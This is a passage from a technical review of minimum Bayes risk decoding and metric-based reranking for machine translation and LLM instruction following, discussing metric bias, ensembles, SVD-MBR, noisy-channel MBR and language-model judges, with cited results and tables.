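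The smaller model's samples were probably worse both as candidates and as pseudo-references. To separate the two effects, Freitag and colleagues combined candidates from one model with pseudo-references from the other. The large model's candidates with the small model's pseudo-references reached a BLEURT score of 76.2, and the reverse reached 73.0. Poor candidates therefore reduced quality more than poor pseudo-references did, at least as measured by BLEURT itself.

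QE reranking did even worse than beam search. Freitag and colleagues used two reference-free versions of COMET to choose from the large model's 1,000 samples. Each version scored its choices higher than the output of beam search or MBR, but the raters scored those choices at only 4.05 and 3.44. Some were unrelated to the source sentence, and MBR would have penalised these for being unlike the other samples.

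### The 2024 evaluation

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) translated with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. They sampled 128 translations per source segment and collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs, with one rater per segment. They used greedy decoding as the baseline.

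Human raters generally found translations chosen with a single metric no better than greedy output, and significantly worse in some language pairs. Choosing with MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. MetricX predicts MQM totals, so this drop should mean almost one fewer minor error per segment, but the raters did not find such an improvement.

Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias: MBR seeks out high scores, including those that the metric gives by mistake.

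In one of their examples, goods that have "not yet" shipped become "out of stock" in the chosen translation. This is wrong, because the goods may be in the warehouse, but it reads naturally in a message about a delayed order. A customer who reads it might cancel the order.

Such a translation can score highest in the same way as one with a wrong number. If the metric deducts less for the mistranslation than for clumsy wording, a fluent but wrong translation scores higher than a stiff but faithful one. With 128 samples, there is also a fair chance that at least one contains a fluent mistranslation.

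### Why a different metric does not solve the problem

As a precaution, researchers usually choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs and colleagues found that this was not enough, because other neural metrics also overrated the selected translations. These metrics are trained on much the same human ratings, often starting from similar language models, so their mistakes overlap.

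Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap, which they call metric interference, in more detail in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They ran MBR with 20 candidates from Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialised in translation. The table gives scores for English to Chinese.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET-22 | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
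| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

If a developer chose translations with COMET-22 and then checked them with CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, all three would appear to confirm the choice, but none of them is an independent check. COMET-22 and BLEURT disagree in this translation direction, but all the neural metrics agreed in the other three that Pombal and colleagues tested. chrF fell sharply, but it penalises any change of wording, so its score isn't reliable either.

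Pombal and colleagues studied how selection affects the scores of single sentences. They started from a 7B model with greedy decoding and compared two improvements, switching to the 70B version, which involved no metric, and using MBR with COMET-22. With the switch, COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With MBR, they did so for only about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 contest, showed a similar distortion, with COMET scores too favourable to a Tower-v2 system that had used COMET for MBR. Automatic metrics ranked that system first in every language pair, but human raters did not.

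Pombal and colleagues then tested which metrics ranked this system correctly against other systems. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric agrees with human ratings on both the order of two systems and the statistical confidence in that order.

| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, also used for MBR | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
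| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The metrics not used to choose the translations did no better than COMET-22. chrF has less of the bias but is too inaccurate in other ways to replace them.

To correct the inflated COMET scores, Pombal and colleagues replaced them with predictions from a model trained on translations that no metric had selected. The model predicted a sentence's COMET score from its scores on the other four metrics. Accuracy hardly changed when measured against all rivals, and rose from 0.678 to 0.685 against the strongest ones. The best of several variants reached 0.866 against all rivals, but picking the best variant on one test set exaggerates its accuracy.

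The bias is weaker when a metric only selects training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on data filtered with different metrics, and each model scored best on the metric used to filter its data. But filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric, including chrF and BLEU.

### Choosing with several metrics at once

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by letting several metrics choose together. Each metric scores all the candidates, and each set of scores becomes a ranking, with 1 for the best candidate. The method then averages each candidate's ranks over the *M* metrics and outputs the candidate with the lowest average:

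$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{rank}_m(h)$$

Raters found translations chosen by such an ensemble significantly better than greedy output (*p* < 0.001).

An invented example with three metrics shows why this can avoid a bad choice.

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "not yet shipped", slightly stiff | 2 | 1 | 2 | **1.67** |
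| Says "out of stock", fluent | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Leaves out a detail | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

Metric 1 alone would choose the mistranslation, and metric 3 alone would choose the omission. The faithful candidate wins because all three metrics rank it first or second.

The benefit depends on how far the metrics make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of *M* metrics all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

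$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging four metrics with unrelated errors halves the typical error of a single metric. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four metrics reduces it by only 21%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 29%. These figures are for averaged scores, but averaged ranks should behave similarly. Adding another metric from the same family therefore helps little, and averaging cannot remove a fault that all the metrics share.

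Using ranks avoids putting MetricX's error points and COMET's quality scores on a common scale, but it discards the distances between scores, so a candidate that is far ahead on one metric gets no more credit than one that is barely ahead. The ensemble also needs a separate table of pairwise scores for each reference-based metric. Every metric in the ensemble becomes unsuitable for evaluating the result, so adding metrics increases the developers' need for human raters.

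Kovacs and colleagues also describe QE filtering, a two-stage selection like the one in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, in which a QE metric shortens the list of candidates before MBR. If one metric overrates a mistranslation, the other may still score it low, unless both have the same fault. The QE metric also no longer makes the final choice, which it did very badly in 2021.

### Why the two studies disagree

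The most obvious difference is the quality of the translation model, and the 2021 results already suggest that it matters. Beam search had an average error total of 2.03 into German, which BLEURT 0.1 reduced by 0.46. The total for beam search into English was only 0.345, and the better BLEURT version reduced it by 0.07.

Translation systems improved a great deal between the two studies. Kim and colleagues looked up how WMT raters ranked human translations against machine output. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. For English to German, the two human translations came sixth and ninth out of 19.

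When nearly all of a model's samples are good, they differ little in quality, but the metric's errors may be as large as ever. The following figures come from a simple analytical model, not from either study. Assume that the candidates' true quality and the metric's errors are unrelated and normally distributed, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 128 candidates is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the average score. Assume also that greedy output is 0.9 standard deviations better than the average sample. This is close to the result for beam search in the 2021 study, where its median rank among the 1,000 samples was 181 according to BLEURT.

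| Spread of true quality | Gain in metric score | Real gain | Real gain from greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

All gains are relative to an average sample. When the candidates differ less in quality, the metric score still rises by 2.7, but the real gain is close to zero and greedy decoding does slightly better. This matches the general result from 2024.

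It does not explain why some language pairs got significantly worse. Under these assumptions, greedy decoding can be at most 0.08 ahead, whatever the spread of quality. A larger loss requires a systematic fault, in which the metric repeatedly scores some kind of bad translation above a good one.

One such fault may be a preference for fluency over accuracy, which would fit the "out of stock" translation. But a single example cannot show how common the fault is, and the 2021 results are evidence against it, since mistranslations and omissions fell along with awkward phrasing. The two findings could both be true, because a weak model makes many gross errors of meaning that a metric can detect, while a strong model's remaining errors may be too subtle for it to detect. Comparing the numbers of accuracy and fluency errors in the 2024 ratings would properly test whether the metrics prefer fluency.

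Having only one rater per segment is a weaker explanation. One person's judgement is noisy, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. But noise alone would seldom produce significant losses, and the same study was precise enough to detect the ensemble's improvement.

The studies also differ in the number of samples, the metrics and the baseline. The 2021 study did not test COMET or MetricX as an MBR utility, so its positive result for BLEURT may not apply to them. *Quality-Aware Decoding* provides some independent support for the 2021 result, since its raters usually preferred translations chosen with learned metrics to beam search output.

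MBR did not work at all with the 93-million-parameter model, apparently because its samples were too poor. The benefit of MBR therefore does not always shrink as models get stronger. It may be largest for models of medium strength, whose samples include good translations but also many errors that a metric can recognise.

### Human ratings from 2025

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) report more favourable human ratings. They drew 1,024 translations from each of five Qwen2.5 language models and used CometKiwi, a QE metric, to choose one. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English-to-Japanese segments per setting using the ESA protocol, where higher scores are better.

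| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection improved the ratings for every model, and the largest model's selected translations scored slightly above the human reference, at 73.5. The gains were much smaller for the larger models, perhaps because selection has less room to improve the output of better translators.

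This does not overturn the 2024 result, because the baseline is different. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, drawn at a temperature of 1.0, rather than with greedy output. Greedy decoding usually does better than a random sample, so it alone might have achieved much of the 5-point gain for the largest model. The evaluation is also small, with 50 segments and one language pair.

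Tan and colleagues write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with a single candidate, often by a wide margin. Their figures only partly support this. The 3-billion-parameter model's selected translations scored below single samples from the two largest models, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one by only 0.3 points.

Most of these models write Icelandic badly, and selection for English to Icelandic failed in a way that is obvious without human ratings. In one example, a single sample translating a text about oversight of jails is garbled Icelandic, with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 1,024 samples scores 0.80 but is almost entirely in Chinese. The reference-based neural metrics also rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while chrF++ fell for every model except the largest.

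An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests a cause. Replacing the reference with a translation into a third language worsened the MetricX-24 score by only 0.78 error points on average, while replacing it with a neighbouring sentence in the correct language worsened it by 7.11 points. The metric evidently responds to meaning across languages and gives little weight to which language the text is in. Neural metrics share this fault, so an ensemble of them would not remove it, but a simple language check would.

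### Recent work without human raters

Choosing translations by metric has become routine since 2024. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT contests used some form of reranking, either to choose outputs or to build training data. Yet much of the research still relies on automatic scores.

Chen and colleagues tested a method that generates candidates in batches and stops once the best score levels off. Besides the usual metrics, they used a language model, Gemma 4 31B, to mark errors following MQM. The table gives Gemma's scores on WMT24 for QE reranking with CometKiwi, where values closer to zero are better. The early-stopping column shows the fastest of the three settings in the paper's main results.

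| Translation model | All 512 candidates | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −7.91 | −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | −3.12 | −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | −2.37 | −2.03 |

For all three models, CometKiwi gave higher scores to the translations chosen from all 512 candidates than to those chosen from fewer. The language model did so only for Qwen3, which produced the worst translations. For the two models specialised in translation, it gave higher scores to the translations chosen from fewer candidates. Metric bias would produce this pattern, which again appears in the stronger models. However, a language model is not a human rater and may have its own biases. When Pombal and colleagues used the language model Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its own ratings rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 and chrF scores fell.

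With MBR and COMET-22, stopping early barely changed the language model's scores for the two specialised models. For Hy-MT2, MBR with all 512 candidates scored −1.79, clearly better than QE reranking. Comparing candidates with each other may still protect against bad choices, as it did in 2021.

In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) measured how much each sentence gains from up to 1,024 candidates. They used COMET-22 both as the MBR utility and as the evaluation metric, and acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to other measures. For one of the models, which has 2 billion parameters and is specialized for translation, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates.

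The model's uncertainty about its next token during greedy decoding was the best predictor of the total gain. Its rank correlation with the gain, as measured by COMET-22, was between 0.57 and 0.69 for MBR, depending on the model, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for QE reranking with CometKiwi. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues suggest that the correlation was higher for MBR partly because MBR optimised the same metric that measured the gain. An uncertain model produces more varied samples, which give selection more chances to find a better translation but also more chances to pick one that the metric overrates.

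*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), which studies longer texts, lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and adds that human ratings would have helped show how far its selected translations overfit the metrics.

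## Corrections applied to the table of pairwise scores

An ensemble of metrics reduces metric bias, but each reference-based metric needs its own table of pairwise scores. Two methods from 2026 try to choose better outputs using a single table. SVD-MBR keeps only the table's strongest patterns and treats the rest as noise. Noisy-channel MBR also uses the scores obtained by swapping candidate and reference. The gains on automatic metrics were small, and neither method has been shown to improve human ratings of the translations. If a metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, SVD-MBR will not correct the error.

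### A table with few independent patterns

Trabelsi and colleagues based matrix completion on their finding that pairwise score matrices are close to low rank for both chrF and MetricX. They compare this to film recommendations, where people with similar tastes give similar ratings. Likewise, two similar pseudo-references should produce similar scores for the same candidates.

Low rank means that a short vector for each candidate and a short vector for each pseudo-reference are enough to reproduce the table:

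$$u(h_i, r_j) \approx a_i^\top b_j$$

The right-hand side is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. So a metric that is non-linear in general can behave almost like an inner product on one sentence's samples.

Low rank in the table of scores is a much weaker condition than Assumption 1, the inner-product condition in the convergence theorem of Ichihara and colleagues. Assumption 1 requires one fixed function that turns any text into a vector, whether candidate or reference. In a low-rank table, candidates and references have separate vectors, which are derived from the scores and exist only for texts the metric has already scored. The theorem needs a bound for every possible output, so low rank on a few hundred samples is not enough for it to apply to COMET or MetricX.

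The raw singular values partly reflect the average score, so Soetedjo and colleagues subtracted the average to get a better measure. The strongest component then accounted for 76.5% of the variance with COMET and 48.4% with BLEU. COMET's tables have one dominant pattern, but nearly a quarter of the variance lies outside it, and the differences between the best candidates may be smaller than the variation outside it.

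### How SVD-MBR changes the choice

SVD-MBR uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into a sum of simple tables called components, ordered by size. Each component is a column of numbers, one for each candidate, multiplied by a row of numbers, one for each pseudo-reference. The method has four steps.

1. Subtract the mean of the whole table from every score and divide by the standard deviation of the whole table.
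2. Decompose the table and keep the *k* largest components, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3.
3. Add these components together to get a simplified table.
4. Average each row and output the candidate with the highest average.

Step 1 alone does not change MBR's choice. Standardising each row separately would give every candidate an average of zero, so they would all tie. Standardising each column separately would change how much each pseudo-reference counts.

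The train example shows the effect of the later steps. A and B are correct translations, and C is the mistranslation. The averages below are back on the original scale.

| Candidate | Full table | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.820** | 0.813 | **0.830** |
| B | 0.790 | **0.818** | 0.803 |
| C | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.710 |

With one component, the method's output changes from A to B. It ranks candidates by a weighted sum of their standardised scores, with weights of 0.52 for pseudo-reference A, 0.62 for B and −0.59 for C. Because the weight for C, the mistranslation, is negative, B benefits from scoring lower than A against it. This helps here, but the decomposition does not identify which pseudo-reference is wrong. If the three samples were A, C and C, the correct translation, A, would get the negative weight and the method would output C, as ordinary MBR does.

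### The baseline and the gains

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method on the 2,037 English-to-German sentences of WMT22, with 256 samples per sentence from the M2M100 translation model. The table shows the results with COMET as the utility. The third column divides MBR's gain by the largest gain possible on that metric from the same candidates. The last two columns show the further change that SVD-MBR makes.

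| Evaluation metric | Gain from MBR | Share of possible gain | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +8.00 | 75% | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| CometKiwi | +4.86 | 56% | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| BLEURT | +3.34 | 24% | −0.04 | +0.13 |
| BERTScore | +0.94 | 13% | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| chrF | +0.55 | 4% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| BLEU | −0.50 | below 0 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

Soetedjo and colleagues interpret a gain of 8 COMET points with a loss of half a BLEU point as overfitting to COMET. The BLEU loss alone is weak evidence of lower quality, and chrF, the other overlap metric, rose slightly. In the 2021 human evaluation, BLEU fell much further with BLEURT as the utility, but raters still found fewer errors.

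The shares of the possible gain are more suggestive of metric bias, since they are largest for COMET and the closely related CometKiwi. But a real improvement that these two metrics detect better than the others do would produce the same pattern, and only human ratings could distinguish between the two explanations.

SVD-MBR does not seem to reduce overfitting to COMET, which should lower the COMET score and raise the others. With two components, COMET rose more than any other metric, and BLEU fell a little further. The COMET score rose for 129 sentences, fell for 47 and stayed the same for 1,861. The average of the other five metrics, after putting them on a common scale, did not improve significantly. COMET probably rose because the simplified table gives a slightly more accurate estimate of how a candidate will score on COMET against the human reference. This is useful, but it does not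 correct COMET's mistakes.

The BLEURT results fit the overfitting explanation better. MBR with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 7.36 points and lowered BLEU by 1.38. Keeping one component reduced the BLEURT gain by 1.01 points and the BLEU loss by 0.56, while COMET and CometKiwi rose slightly. The average of the other metrics improved for 327 sentences and worsened for 235.

The best number of components depends on the utility, and the paper compares the settings on the test set itself. No setting helped when the utility was BLEU. In one failure, the source sentence was "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?" Ordinary MBR translated it correctly, and SVD-MBR chose a German sentence that names customs duties twice. The two translations have the same BLEU score, but the COMET score drops from 94.1 to 59.4.

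No human rated any of these translations. Soetedjo and colleagues say this was deliberate, because they aimed to reduce overfitting rather than achieve gains in human preference. But agreement among automatic metrics cannot establish that a method has reduced overfitting.

The closest human evidence is Trabelsi and colleagues' small test of matrix completion, which also relies on a low-rank estimate of the table. They had suggested that the estimate might act as a kind of regularisation, but the translators found fewer errors with full MBR than with matrix completion. This is weak evidence about SVD-MBR, because matrix completion starts from only one sixteenth of the scores, while SVD-MBR starts from all of them.

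### Irregular errors and shared errors

Discarding the small components can remove irregular errors, such as a score that is too high for one pair of texts. But averaging already greatly reduces these errors. If each score had an independent error of 4 points, the average over 256 pseudo-references would have an error of 0.25 points. This may be why the method changed so few choices. With COMET and one component, it made the same choice as ordinary MBR for about 1,780 of the 2,037 sentences.

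SVD-MBR does not correct errors that recur in every column. In the earlier example of the 9:50 train, the translation with the wrong time averaged 0.86 and the clumsy but correct one averaged 0.80. If each candidate gets the same score against every pseudo-reference, the standardised table has exactly one component. SVD-MBR keeps that component, so it still chooses the translation with the wrong time.

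Real tables also vary by column, because all candidates score low against some pseudo-references. If each score is the sum of one number for the candidate and one for the pseudo-reference, two components reproduce the table exactly. Any bonus that the metric wrongly gives a candidate in every column becomes part of that candidate's number. The variation by column may also explain why two components sometimes worked better than one, since a single component generally cannot represent variation across both candidates and pseudo-references.

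The faults found in COMET are mostly shared across pseudo-references. Insensitivity to numbers or a preference for fluent wording affects a candidate's score against most pseudo-references, so a method that uses only the table of scores cannot distinguish these faults from real quality.

Soetedjo and colleagues offer evidence that the discarded part is noise. For neural metrics, they report that sentences whose simplified table differs more from the original tend to gain more on the other metrics. But the rank correlation was only 0.07 with COMET, 256 pseudo-references and one component.

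### Swapping the candidate and the reference

*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, presented at ICML in July 2026, starts from the fact that *u(h, r)* and *u(r, h)* can differ, as they generally do with COMET. Ordinary MBR uses only one of these scores.

The method first rescales the scores so that they behave like probabilities:

$$P(h_i \mid r_j) = \frac{u(h_i, r_j)}{\sum_{i'} u(h_{i'}, r_j)}, \qquad P(r_j) = \frac{\sum_{i'} u(h_{i'}, r_j)}{\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'} u(h_{i'}, r_{j'})}$$

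The left-hand quantity is a candidate's share of its column, and the right-hand one is the column's share of the whole table. Their product is proportional to $u(h_i, r_j)$, so adding up the products for each candidate gives the same choice as MBR. The swapped scores $u(r_j, h_i)$ supply two more quantities, $P(r_j \mid h_i)$ and $P(h_i)$. The method then combines all four, each with its own weight:

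$$\hat h = \arg\max_{h_i} \sum_j \sqrt{P(r_j \mid h_i)^{\alpha}\, P(h_i)^{\beta}\, P(h_i \mid r_j)^{\gamma}\, P(r_j)^{\delta}}$$

With all four weights at 1, each term is proportional to the geometric mean of the scores in the two directions. When the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, exchanging the table's rows and columns gives the swapped scores, so the metric does not have to run again.

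As written, the formula reduces to ordinary MBR when $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are 2 and the other weights are 0. The paper instead sets $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 1 and drops the square root, on the grounds that this leaves the ranking unchanged. Dropping the root can change the ranking, because the formula takes the root of each term before adding them up. For example, if one candidate scores 0.49 against both of two pseudo-references and another scores 1.00 and 0.04, the second has the higher average (0.52 against 0.49), but the first has the higher average root (0.70 against 0.60).

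*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* tested translation between English and each of German, Japanese and Chinese on the WMT22 and WMT23 test sets. It tried nine values from 0 to 2 for each of four weights, or 6,561 combinations, with BLEU, chrF, COMET and BERTScore as utilities. It evaluated the outputs with the same four metrics.

Increasing the weight $\alpha$ on the swapped term $P(r_j \mid h_i)$ steadily lowered the results with BLEU and chrF, and lowered them with COMET once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.25. With BERTScore it raised them, at least up to a weight of about 1.25. This is odd because the method is meant to deal with asymmetry, and the F1 version of BERTScore gives the same score in both directions. The swapped scores therefore contain no new information, so the gain must come from rescaling and reweighting the original ones. COMET is asymmetric, but scoring in the other direction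 seems to add little.

The weight on $P(r_j)$ determines how much extra influence a pseudo-reference gets when many candidates score well against it. Increasing the weight steadily improved results with BLEU and BERTScore, but with COMET the best weight was often near 1 and sometimes lower. With BERTScore, the curves for summarisation and image captioning were similar to those for translation, which suggests that good weights depend more on the metric than on the task.

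Picking the best of thousands of combinations of weights on a test set makes almost any method look better, so the fairest figure comes from new data. The weights that worked best for English to German on WMT22 raised the chrF score on WMT23 from 50.05 to 50.18. The paper gives no such figure for COMET and reports no human ratings. Its abstract says only that suitable weights "may lead to improvements" over ordinary MBR.

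### Averaging over imperfect estimates

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, treat each column of the table as a separate estimate of the candidates' quality and MBR as an ensemble that averages them. Let $q_i$ be the human score of candidate *i*, $u_{ij}$ its score against pseudo-reference *j*, and $\bar u_i$ its average score. Averaged over all candidates and pseudo-references, the squared error of MBR's estimate then splits exactly into two parts:

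$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i - \bar u_i)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(u_{ij} - \bar u_i)^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

If the human score is 0.8 and two pseudo-references give 0.7 and 0.9, the bias and diversity are both 0.01 and cancel, so the error is zero. If both give 0.9, the bias is still 0.01 but the diversity is zero, so the error is 0.01. Diversity helps only when the errors point in different directions, and Kamigaito and colleagues prove that changing it generally changes the bias too. For example, adding random noise to every score increases both without reducing the error. They also tried to make the metric more diverse by training eight versions of COMET from different random starting points. With 64 plain samples per sentence, using all eight raised the English-to-German score only from 85.9 to 86.1. Versions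 trained on the same ratings probably share most of their mistakes.

Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, fill the columns with versions of the source sentence instead of the model's other translations. They paraphrase the source 16 times, score each candidate against the original and all the paraphrases with CometKiwi, and choose the candidate with the highest average. QE reranking is the special case that uses only the original. Because the scores don't depend on the other translations, a mistranslation cannot win just by being common among the samples. For English to German with TowerInstruct-13B, a language model specialised in translation, and 128 candidates, this raised the xCOMET score from 88.76 with QE reranking to 89.47, compared with 89.19 for MBR with COMET-22. The MetricX error score fell from 2.56 to 2.44, close to MBR's 2.46, but BLEU also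 fell, from 29.40 to 27.19. For Chinese to English, xCOMET rose by only 0.06. Lyu and colleagues suggest that CometKiwi is too sensitive to the exact wording of the source, which averaging over paraphrases would correct. They chose xCOMET and MetricX as evaluation metrics because both were trained on MQM ratings, whereas CometKiwi was trained on direct assessments. However, MetricX-24 was also trained on direct assessments, so the separation is incomplete. They collected no human ratings, and they warn that the method may favour "universal translations", which a QE metric scores highly even when they are unrelated to the source.

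## A language model judge as the utility for instruction following

COMET and MetricX score translations, so they cannot choose between answers to a request such as "Plan a weekend in Kyoto". For open-ended requests, researchers often use a language model as a judge, which reads the request and an answer and writes a score. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used such a judge as the utility for MBR, giving it each candidate with another sample as the reference. This worked better than having the same judge score each candidate without a reference. But a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, used no references and did slightly better than the paper's main judge.

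### The judge and the tests

Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt from each of five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely tokens and so makes the answers fairly similar. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a small language model fine-tuned for evaluation. It received the prompt, a scoring rubric, a candidate and a pseudo-reference, then wrote an explanation and a score from 1 to 5.

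AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often a grader prefers an answer over GPT-4's, corrected for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and the grader scores each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o graded both. The table gives the change from greedy decoding, averaged over the five models.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest of the 30 answers | −3.5 | −0.04 |
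| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Prometheus, no references | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Starling reward model, no references | – | +0.34 |

For comparison, moving from the 13-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with greedy decoding gained 3.8 points on AlpacaEval. Using the small judge also raised the scores of much larger models, including Llama-3-70B, which went from 42.7% to 46.0%.

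### References or finer scores

Picking the answer with the highest direct score is called best-of-N sampling and corresponds to QE reranking in translation. With 30 candidates and only five possible scores, at least six candidates must share a score. If several share the top score, the choice between them is arbitrary. MBR averages 30 scores per candidate, so it can separate candidates that differ by a thirtieth of a point. Part of MBR's advantage may therefore come from averaging, and that part would remain if the judge scored each candidate 30 times without a reference. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges are poor at scoring without references and that averaging reduces the effect of their mistakes, but they leave testing these explanations to future work.

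Their results with other judges suggest that references do help. On MT-Bench, MBR beat direct scoring with all six judges. The largest difference was with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, where scores rose by 0.41 points with references and 0.06 without. This judge used a scale of 1 to 10, so ties are a less likely explanation, unless it gave most answers the same few scores.

Starling-RM-7B, however, beat MBR with Prometheus-2-7B for three of the five generators, using 30 runs per prompt where MBR needs 900. Its scores are continuous, so they rarely tie. Wu and colleagues attribute its advantage to these finer scores and to its training, which may suit chat better. MBR overtook it only with much larger judges. Comparison with other samples therefore seems to compensate for a judge's weakness at direct scoring, and a scorer that is already good at direct scoring may not need it.

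Other methods produce finer scores with less computation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 0 to 10 with true-or-false verdicts as training rewards. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings but were not consistently more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) averaged the scores on a five-point scale, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, which gives a fractional score.

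### Whether the grader shares the judge's preferences

GPT-4o did not choose any of the answers, but it may give high scores to the same features as the judges that did. Small judges such as Prometheus are trained on evaluations written by stronger models, and Prometheus's scores correlate strongly with GPT-4's. A similar problem arises when metrics related to COMET seem to confirm its choices.

To check for bias towards GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the MBR scores for Llama-3-8B's answers to the same prompt. The average correlation was 0.12 for Prometheus-2-7B, and they conclude that their judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o. However, a low correlation does not rule out bias. MBR can raise GPT-4o's scores only as far as the judge and GPT-4o agree, and that agreement may reflect quality or shared preferences. Judges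 with higher correlations generally produced larger gains, as we would expect in either case.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language model judges make the same mistakes. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different companies.

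Prometheus and the judge that scored the results may both prefer long answers, but this probably explains little of the gain. MBR with Prometheus chose slightly longer answers than greedy decoding produced. However, AlpacaEval corrects for length, and on MT-Bench, which does not, choosing the longest answer scored slightly below greedy decoding.

Judges that compare two answers may also favour one because of its position. *TrustJudge* (2025) explicitly warns against this in its judge prompt. MBR with separate scores avoids most of the problem, because every candidate appears in the same place in the prompt, and a constant bonus for that place would not change the ranking. A judge that reads all the samples at once can still be affected by their order. Wu and colleagues tried a method like this, in which the generator reads all 30 answers and names the most consistent one. For Llama-3.1-8B,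 it scored 37.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.2% for MBR and 34.2% for greedy decoding, but the test does not show whether order effects caused the gap with MBR.

Human ratings would be the best check, but the study has few. Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers from Llama-2-70B. They preferred the MBR answer in 18 pairs and the greedy answer in 10, and had no preference in 32. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues say these ratings rule out reward hacking in their experiments, but 28 decided comparisons are too few to establish that. For direct scoring with Prometheus, the split was 13 to 11.

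### Requests with several kinds of good answer

Good answers to the same request may have little in common, unlike good translations of the same sentence, which usually mean the same thing. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps disconnecting. The prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR with BLEURT picks an answer that mixes them. MBR scored every candidate against every reference here, so the mixing did not come from averaging the references, which can also cause it.

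The invented scores below show how this happens. The pseudo-references are two sets of steps and three emails.

| Candidate | Against steps | Against emails | Average | Average with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Email | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.48** |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** | 0 |

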